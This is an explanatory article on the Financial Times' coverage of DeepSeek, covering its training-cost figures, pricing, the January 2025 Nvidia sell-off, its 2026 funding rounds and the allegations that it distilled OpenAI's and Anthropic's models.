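# Financial Times reporting on DeepSeek and the AI race

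## What is DeepSeek, and what did the Financial Times report about it?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. Technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. People have argued since then about how much the model cost, whether DeepSeek had copied from the American company OpenAI, and whether US limits on chip sales to China were working. The Financial Times (FT), a business newspaper published in London, covered each of these disputes and broke some of the news in them.

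### A hedge fund's research lab

Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and DeepSeek in July 2023, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language coverage. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning its computers search market data for patterns and trade on them. This takes a lot of computing power. According to a WeChat post cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the fund had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2022. The US government restricted sales of those chips to China soon afterwards. So DeepSeek began with access to hardware that later Chinese start-ups could not easily buy, and with engineers who already knew how to use it efficiently.

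The FT's long analysis from early 2025, which ran in The Irish Times as *The global AI race*, described DeepSeek as a pure research lab, closer to the early days of OpenAI or Britain's DeepMind than to an ordinary start-up. The FT explained that state-owned funds had taken on a larger role in Chinese venture finance and that founders felt pressure to guarantee returns. Liang did not face that pressure because he had taken no outside money. An investor told the paper that staff had no specific titles or reporting lines. Schneider and colleagues write that the company mostly hired people born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. In two interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang put innovation ahead of early profit.

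### Models, training and chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next fragment of a text. These fragments are called tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 700,000 words. In training, the developer sets the parameters by running enormous amounts of text through the model, comparing its predictions with what actually came next, and repeatedly making slight adjustments. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of it in parallel, which Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) do very well. Engineers measure this work in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

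DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful than its best ones to comply with US export limits. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training to make it a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. Fortune (2025) judged that R1 matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

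Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, on how a model learns to reason in written steps. Developers give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and reward it for correct answers without showing it a method. The model learns to split problems into intermediate calculations and picks up various ways of "going back and forth to figure things out". A developer pays for a training run only once, but writing pages of working for each question adds to the cost of chip time whenever someone uses the model. The Financial Times column *Big Tech is moving on from the DeepSeek shock* said that across the industry, much of the computing behind reasoning is a variable cost, incurred after the user has typed a prompt.

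DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. V3.2, a successor from late 2025, is a 690-gigabyte file. Open weights are less than full open source because they don't include the text that the model learned from. Outsiders can test what R1 can do, and many have. But they can learn very little from the parameters about what the training cost, which chips were used or whose text the model learned from, so reporters had to rely on people and documents for that information.

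### What the FT published

Eleanor Olcott, the FT's China technology correspondent, first wrote about DeepSeek in the summer of 2024, according to the notes to the Financial Times podcast episode *The story behind DeepSeek’s breakthrough*. Schneider and colleagues write that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company at that time.

*How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) was the first big piece, a feature that introduced the company to a general business readership on 24 January 2025, three days before the market fell. The Chinese news site Huanqiu carried a translation, apparently of this feature, credited to Olcott and others. It reported that unnamed industry insiders considered DeepSeek formidable because it shared its breakthroughs instead of guarding them for profit. Ritwik Gupta, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, argued that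 the first to train a given kind of model must spend heavily, while those who follow can do it faster and for less.

The DeepSeek story reached the markets on 27 January, when Fortune (2025) reported technology shares tumbling around the world. The FT's market reports covered the same fall, but its opinion writers were calmer. Foley, in *DeepSeek changes rules of AI's great game*, compared the episode with the "China shock", the surge in cheap Chinese imports that closed Western factories but also made Western households richer. He argued that most businesses need a reliable, good-enough model rather than the best one, so cheap reasoning models could raise profits at nearly all companies except those selling expensive ones. This forecast depends on DeepSeek's low prices lasting and spreading.

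In a scoop on 28–29 January, the FT reported OpenAI's claim to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. The long analysis, headlined with the question of whether China was catching up to the US, appeared within days and covered that allegation in one sentence. Most of the piece quotes people disagreeing on the record. Helen Toner, a policy analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, described DeepSeek as one of China's fast followers and said the real change would come if it pushed the frontier itself. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics saw proof that Chinese companies could offset some of the effect of US export controls with better software. The two views are compatible, and the FT did not choose between them.

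On 14 August 2025, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) reported trouble with training on processors from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In February 2026 the paper reported on V4, DeepSeek's next main model. On 14 July 2026 it reported on fundraising talks, and Reuters summarised that report the same day in *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round, FT reports* (2026), published by The Express Tribune.

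### What a source can establish

These articles mix several sorts of evidence, sometimes within one paragraph, and a reader has to weigh each differently.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure and OpenAI's allegation are both company statements, and OpenAI is a competitor of DeepSeek. Such statements put a company on record and give outsiders a claim to check, but they do not establish that the claim is true. The FT usually worded them carefully ("claimed", "claims to have evidence"), but its long analysis mistakenly attached the $5.6 million to R1, when DeepSeek had given that figure for the final training run of V3.

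When a source is named, readers can consider what that person knows and wants. When Mark Zuckerberg told the FT's readers that the world's standard open model ought to be American, he was speaking as head of Meta, which makes the best-known American open models. He may well be right, but his statement is much better evidence of Meta's position than of the national interest. Toner and Zhang had less at stake commercially, but they were outside DeepSeek, so their judgements are only as strong as their reasoning from public facts.

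When sources are anonymous, readers have to trust the newspaper, which knows who they are. Readers can also consider how the newspaper describes them. "Two people with direct knowledge of the matter" are a stronger basis for a claim than an unnamed investor describing the culture of a company he may only have visited. Other outlets that repeat the story add no evidence on their own, because they rely on the same sources. Reuters often notes that it could not verify the report it is repeating.

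Official filings are the firmest evidence about the items a company has to disclose, because a listed company risks a penalty if it misstates an investment to its stock exchange. All of these kinds of evidence appear in the story of DeepSeek's funding, the part of the FT's early account that has changed most.

### From no investors to two rounds in six months

DeepSeek had no outside funding in early 2025, and the FT used this to explain why the company could behave like a laboratory. By April 2026 there was talk of it raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. On 15 June 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had closed its first funding round, citing two people with direct knowledge. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation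 of over $50 billion, according to the report.

The terms kept Liang in charge. Investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, according to Reuters' summary in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which noted that Reuters had not verified the information. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan, roughly two-fifths of the "external" round. Only China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was exempt from the terms. It invested directly and kept its votes and its freedom to sell. These arrangements complicate the FT's 2025 explanation but don't quite overturn it. Most of the new shareholders have no power to demand quick returns, but the one with a vote is a state fund, the kind of investor the FT had described as the source of pressure on other start-ups.

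The FT reported DeepSeek's $52 billion valuation two days before a company filing confirmed it. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had to disclose a subsidiary's indirect stake in DeepSeek. Its 16 July filing put the round at about 50 billion yuan and the valuation, including the new money, at more than 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion, as reported in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Accounts differ on when the round was completed. The FT said around the end of May, while others say June.

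The FT reported on 14 July that DeepSeek had already begun preliminary talks about a second round, at a valuation of about $71 billion before any new money. That was more than a third higher than the $52 billion of roughly six weeks earlier. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg on 25 July that the company had told prospective investors it was pausing the round. In early August the Chinese magazine Caijing reported that the round had resumed, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. DeepSeek was now seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74.1 billion) before the investment.

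DeepSeek raised about twice what it had sought. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported the total for the news site Semafor on 22 October and noted that the company had raised its target twice. The Wall Street Journal also described a completed $15 billion round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The Information reported on 30 October that nearly 30 investors took part, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman together put in another 10 billion. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* put the full sum at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) and the valuation at 615.5 billion. Subtracting the new money from that valuation leaves 510 billion yuan, close to Caijing's figure from August. That agreement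 is reassuring, though these accounts rely on unnamed people rather than a filing like Korrun's. The size of the round looks solid, but the breakdown by type of investor, with state capital at 27%, is less certain.

DeepSeek had turned investors away for more than two years. The sources behind the October reports said it now wanted so much money because the price of Nvidia servers in China was soaring and it wished to hold reserves in case the AI boom collapses. TMTPost also reports that in the first seven months of 2026 DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in revenue, made a net loss of more than 700 million, and spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure, more than twenty times its revenue. The same article says annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion in about three months, but 475 million yuan in seven months is only about $120 million a year. Both figures can be right only if sales jumped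 very late in that period or after it. TMTPost's November analysis, *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, attributes the need for money to DeepSeek now having to pay for both research on its next model and inference on the models customers already use. It adds that more efficient training does not remove the cost of inference.

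## What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure measure, and why did Nvidia's shares fall?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the chip time for one training run of DeepSeek-V3, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. In January 2025, many people took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI. Spending 11 billion yuan, about $1.6 billion, on infrastructure in seven months seems hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reputation for having built one of the world's best models for $5.6 million, but the two figures measure different things.

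### From chip-hours to dollars

DeepSeek explained the calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nearly all the GPU time went to pre-training, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, so pre-training took about 55 days and 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text that V3 can handle at once, and 5,000 on post-training, which shapes how the model responds to people. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

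Outsiders can check the hours roughly, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: it consists largely of small sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI, a research group, applied the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

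6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In theory, 2,048 chips could do more than four times as much computation in 55 days as the training run required. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used around 23% of the chips' capacity, which is unspectacular, and found no evidence that the company had understated its costs. If the run had secretly taken more hours, DeepSeek would have been using its chips even less efficiently. Epoch AI thought it was harder to explain why the run had cost so much, and pointed to the time that chips spend passing data between the model's experts on different machines.

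*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs and reached a similar number of GPU-hours, about 2.5 million, but a cost of only $2.9 million, which implies a price of a little under $1.20 an hour. The two calculations differ by about a tenth in GPU-hours and by nearly half in cost, so the hours are the more solid part of DeepSeek's claim. Even the estimate of hours relies on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took the figure at face value but pointed out that outsiders can verify a model's size but not its token count. He also stressed, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, how much of the spending fell outside the training run.

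DeepSeek had stated that limit itself, in the same paragraph as the total. The sum leaves out earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component of a model and retrain it to see what that component contributes. It also leaves out salaries and the work of collecting and cleaning data. It may partly cover chip purchases, since a rental price normally recovers part of what the owner paid, but two months' rent on 2,048 chips is far less than the cost of owning thousands of them for years. Few people mentioned that the total also leaves out building an internal model of the R1 series, which DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are far too few to include that work.

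*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert. He considered the final run a useful measure of efficiency but "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost".

### The extra cost of R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The cost given was $294,000, which CTV News described as the first estimate the company had released. The estimate assumes the same rate of $2 an hour.

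| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1-Zero was an experimental model that learned to reason through trial and reward alone. DeepSeek cleaned up some of its answers and trained V3's base model on them, along with other examples, to make the early stage of further training more stable. It then ran more reward-based training to produce R1. The R1-Zero stage used 512 chips for about 198 hours.

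Epoch AI had estimated early in 2025 that this work cost about $1 million. That was more than three times too high, mainly because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each step, which it had flagged as its biggest uncertainty. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together the two runs come to $5.87 million. The table counts only H800 hours, so it excludes DeepSeek's earlier trial on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used A100 chips.

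The FT's long analysis in The Irish Times mistakenly gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1's "final training step", about nineteen times the actual amount. The FT did warn readers that the figure omitted computing infrastructure and previous training runs, and that warning matters more than attributing the figure to the wrong model. Another FT article, part of which survives in Kowatek's *Why the markets are freaking out about Chinese AI newcomer DeepSeek*, correctly attributed it to V3.

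### The chips High-Flyer already owned

Liang had been buying chips for years before DeepSeek existed. Lazarus (2025) reports in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* that one of his business partners told the FT about meeting a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a 10,000-chip cluster and could not explain why. Liang compared the purchase to buying a piano, in that the buyer can afford it and has people around who are eager to play it.

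The FT also reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and that the fund had spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. CSIS, which cites that report, adds that only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many chips. NSDPI (2025), a University of Virginia policy paper, dates the chip purchase to 2020.

Estimates of what came later are much less reliable. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, cited anonymous industry sources in estimating that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. It put spending on servers at $1.63 billion. Its founder, Dylan Patel, gave the FT a more cautious figure of "well over $500 million" for GPUs, according to *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*, Slashdot's summary of the FT's story. Stanford's Mok, in *Taking Stock of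 the DeepSeek Shock*, valued 10,000 A100s at close to $80 million and 50,000 H800s at another $50 million. The $50 million figure looks like a mistake because it implies $1,000 a chip, an eighth of his price for the older A100. Amodei put 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, just buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million.

DeepSeek also used its chips for other models and for answering customers, so $1.63 billion is not the "real" cost of V3. In January 2025, people mistakenly compared the cost of one company's training run with the cost of other companies' entire building programmes. Amodei offered a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered somewhat better than V3 and which cost "a few $10M's" to train. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper to train, which is impressive but far short of a thousand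 times cheaper.

### What DeepSeek charged

The FT's long analysis also reported that DeepSeek charged 1.4 cents per million tokens generated, against $2.80 for Meta's largest models. DeepSeek's own price list does not support the 1.4-cent figure.

AI companies charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. Input is cheapest when it is cached, meaning the service has recently processed the same text and can reuse the stored work. In its R1 announcement, DeepSeek (2025) listed $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. The FT's figure of 1.4 cents was therefore too low for R1's output by a factor of about 156. V3's output price was lower than R1's, at about $0.30 under a temporary discount and $1.10 from 8 February, but still far above the FT's figure.

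The FT's figure probably came from an old price for cached input on DeepSeek's earlier models, which Willison quoted in August 2024 as $0.014 per million tokens. If so, the comparison set DeepSeek's cheapest input against Meta's output. With the right number, R1 undercut Meta's price by about a fifth instead of by 99.5%. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* (2025) also specified that customers paid the output rate for all of R1's written reasoning, and that the discount did not cover R1.

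R1 was still much cheaper than its closest rival, OpenAI's o1, for which OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, with DeepSeek charging close to what it cost to run the model. A price war would hurt companies that sell access to models, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of Nvidia chips needed for each answer.

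### The sell-off on 27 January 2025

The selling began in Asia, moved through Europe and reached New York on Monday 27 January. Nvidia closed at $118.42, down $24.20 or just under 17%. The company lost $592.7 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any Wall Street stock, which Nvidia had set the previous September. These closing figures come from Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025).

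Shares in some data-centre suppliers fell even further. Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, lost 29.9%, and the power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy lost 28.3% and 20.8%. The power companies' shares had risen because investors expected AI to need enormous amounts of electricity. Microsoft, which buys chips, lost only 2.1%. Investors had evidently lowered their expectations for data-centre construction more than for AI as a whole.

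Articles give different figures for the day because their writers took them at different times. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia down 15% in the morning. The Irish Times' *Billions wiped off tech stocks amid DeepSeek stunning AI advancements* carried an FT market report, written during trading, that had Nvidia down 16% and more than $600 billion gone. A 16% fall from Friday's value would be about $560 billion, so the FT may have taken the two figures at different times. The same report had Siemens Energy, a German maker of electrical equipment, down 20%. Before US markets opened, Foley, writing for Lex, the FT's column on companies and investment, put the combined loss for Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at almost $750 billion, based on early trading prices. The "$1 trillion" in the FT's long analysis referred to the whole stock market. Mok reports that Nvidia regained about 9%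 the next day, which still left it roughly a tenth below Friday's price.

The $5.6 million figure had been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and "should have made people take notice a month ago". In January, far more people could see what DeepSeek had done. R1 appeared to match o1, and users could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1. The free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Olcott and Wu published their FT feature on the Friday, and on the Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". AI shares had also jumped the previous Wednesday, after President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. No one can say how much each event contributed, but together they explain the delay better than the cost figure does.

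### The case for selling

Foley argued that DeepSeek had challenged the belief that more hardware is the key to better AI. That belief supported heavy spending, and analysts expected the largest cloud companies to put almost $300 billion into capital investment in 2025. Much of that money was going to Nvidia, and some of it would be wasted if good models needed far fewer chips.

Investors did not need to be sure of this to sell. Nvidia's shares traded at 56 times its annual earnings, a price based on expectations of many years of growth. If cheap models created a new one-in-three chance that Nvidia's long-run profits would be half what people had expected, that alone would justify a fall of about 17%.

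Chip sales could also fall for a reason that did not depend on the training bill. Jim Tierney of the fund manager AllianceBernstein told the FT that models were becoming commodities much faster than he had thought. Commodities are interchangeable products that compete on price. A company that spends billions on a model may decide to build less if a rival gives away something nearly as good a few months later, because it can't charge enough to recover the money. The FT also raised a worry specific to Nvidia, which was that DeepSeek's engineers had got more out of their chips by writing some code without Cuda, the Nvidia software that helps keep developers tied to its hardware.

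### The case that investors had misread DeepSeek

The research firm Bernstein told clients it was "categorically false" that China had duplicated OpenAI for $5 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America's analysts called the claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs. The analysts at both firms were right about the figure itself, as DeepSeek's report shows. Some researchers suspected that DeepSeek had also saved money by learning from OpenAI's models. But the objection to the figure doesn't address Tierney's concern about how quickly rivals could catch up.

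Amodei argued that even the true saving was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had finished training 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two, so a model like it should cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year before. If Sonnet cost, say, $40 million, V3 should cost about $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

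The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's own team had measured only 1.68-fold a year, counting better algorithms alone. At that rate the same $40 million would have fallen to about $12 million, and V3 would look well ahead of the trend. CSIS cites a separate Epoch AI estimate of threefold a year for algorithms, which gives a little under $7 million and supports Amodei fairly well. V3 looked more extraordinary beside Meta's largest open model, Llama 3 405B, which used 30.8 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. Epoch AI attributed a similar gap with a smaller Llama model to Meta's not having adopted several of V3's design improvements, so the comparison partly reflects how far Meta was behind. Amodei also had a stake in the conclusion, because he competed with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but readers can substitute their own numbers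 into his reasoning.

The third argument was that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected lower costs to increase use, and Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank wrote that "cheaper AI is likely to mean more AI". Economists use the term Jevons paradox for the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. But if each answer takes a tenth of the computing it used to, people must ask for more than ten times as many answers before chip demand rises.

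Amodei's version concerned training, and it is stronger because it does not rely on customers. If a new technique halves the cost of training a $10 million model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, the developer could save $5 million. In practice, he argued, companies keep the budget or raise it, because a more capable model is worth so much more to them. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

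Other defences of Nvidia were less careful. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, told reporters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres. The app does run on a phone, but the full model behind it needs data-centre hardware. Jensen Huang also said that investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*), though as Nvidia's chief executive he would be expected to defend the company.

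### What happened to demand

On 24 January, four days after R1's release, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would spend as much as $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year. A month after the sell-off, Nvidia announced record annual revenue of $130.5 billion and "extraordinary" demand for Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, according to *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (McKenna, 2025). The revenue is weak evidence about DeepSeek's effect, because Nvidia's financial year had ended the day before the shares fell.

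Nvidia's later sales are much better evidence. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that the company had taken $115.8 billion in one quarter, double the figure a year earlier and nearly as much as in the whole of that earlier record year. Data centres supplied about 93% of this, so data-centre sales were running at roughly $430 billion a year. In January 2025 the bank UBS expected large US technology companies to invest $280 billion in AI that year, on everything from chips to buildings. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia also sells to many other firms, but big buyers plainly did not cut back. Judging by its spending on infrastructure, DeepSeek didn't cut back either.

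Anyone who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected chip demand to shrink was wrong about the next two years, but the sale was not necessarily unreasonable. A one-in-three risk fails to materialise two times out of three, and sales might have grown just as fast or faster without DeepSeek. The growth also doesn't show that falling prices caused it, since companies were also racing to build more capable models. The poorest reason for selling was the belief that $5.6 million could buy a leading AI laboratory, which DeepSeek's own report had ruled out a month earlier. Tierney's worry about commodity models was sounder, and Nvidia's revenue doesn't settle it, because chip sales don't show whether the model companies will earn back what they spent.

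## Did DeepSeek train its models on OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI told the FT in January 2025 that it suspected DeepSeek of training its models on answers from OpenAI's models, which can help a company catch up with a rival cheaply. DeepSeek's models almost certainly absorbed some text generated by OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek has said that the web pages it collected contained a lot of it. It is plausible that DeepSeek's staff also deliberately collected OpenAI's answers to train V3 and R1, but this is harder to establish. US agencies now state it as fact, but they have not published records that outsiders could check. The evidence about DeepSeek's later conduct is stronger. How much any copying helped, and whether it broke the law, are separate questions.

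### How distillation works

Distillation uses two models, called the teacher and the student. The student's developer collects many prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then trains the student to reproduce those answers token by token, just as a model learns from ordinary text. The developer does not need the teacher's parameters, so any model that answers questions can be the teacher. If the answers include written reasoning, the student learns to write out reasoning too.

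A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers, then reward the student for high grades. Seetharaman and Arámburo described distillation this way in a February 2026 report for Reuters. A company could therefore truthfully deny copying a rival's answers even if it had used the rival's model to grade its own model's answers.

DeepSeek measured the effect of imitation in *DeepSeek-R1* by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one by trial and reward alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained the other to imitate about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, without any reward training.

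| Test (% correct) | 32B model, reward training only | 32B model, trained on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on every test, though it still fell short of R1 on all of them. DeepSeek considered the distilled model's training far more economical. It concluded that distillation works very well for small models, but that advancing the state of the art may still take stronger base models and more reward training.

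Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It breaches a contract when a customer has agreed not to do it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, as the technology news site AIN (2025) noted in its summary of the FT's story. An accusation of theft goes further, because it requires a law that makes the outputs, or something in them, OpenAI's property.

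### What OpenAI told the FT

The FT's headline on 29 January 2025 was that OpenAI "says it has evidence" DeepSeek used its model to train a competitor. The article's opening paragraphs, carried by OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*, were more cautious. They reported that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation, "which it suspects to be from DeepSeek". OpenAI was apparently surer that somebody had distilled its models than it was about who had done it. According to AIN, the company declined to give details. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said it was still reviewing the signs.

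David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, sounded more certain. He told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", according to a later Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). But *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) presented his remarks as describing evidence that OpenAI held. If so, Sacks gave the accusation official support but did not add a second source.

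The most concrete detail came from Bloomberg, which reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and that Microsoft believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*. The timing fits, since DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 a month later. Still, heavy use of a model does not prove that anyone trained on its answers. DeepSeek openly describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the safety of answers from R1 and its rivals, which is testing rather than training. Outsiders would need to see the accounts' prompts to tell the two apart, and those reports did not include them.

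### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in the version of the R1 paper published in Nature. It said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data (model-generated training text). Some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model might have picked up knowledge from OpenAI indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pre-training. According to Scientific American, its researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

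Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's account "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Both were judging how plausible the account was without being able to check it against the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish with the paper.

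DeepSeek ran one relevant experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. OpenAI released o1 a month later, so the model could not have learned from o1's answers on the web. After about 10,000 steps of reward training, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. A model can evidently learn to reason this way without training on o1's outputs, but the experiment can't show what data DeepSeek used to train R1.

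DeepSeek's denial to the referees also does not fully answer the question, because it concerned only reasoning examples, which made up about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's main supervised training set. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek took part of them from the data it had used to post-train V3. DeepSeek has also disclosed that it licenses datasets from outside suppliers, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, but this does not establish whether any of the licensed text came from other companies' models.

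Some of DeepSeek's critics have overstated what it admitted in the paper. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", and added that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve the model. But the OpenAI text that DeepSeek acknowledges was already on the open web, and collecting web pages that contain ChatGPT answers is quite different from asking ChatGPT for hundreds of thousands of them.

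### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs while preparing its next model. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get round OpenAI's restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. This is a much more specific claim than the "some evidence" of a year earlier, but it mostly concerns what DeepSeek did after R1.

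Anthropic followed on 23 February by accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts were DeepSeek's.

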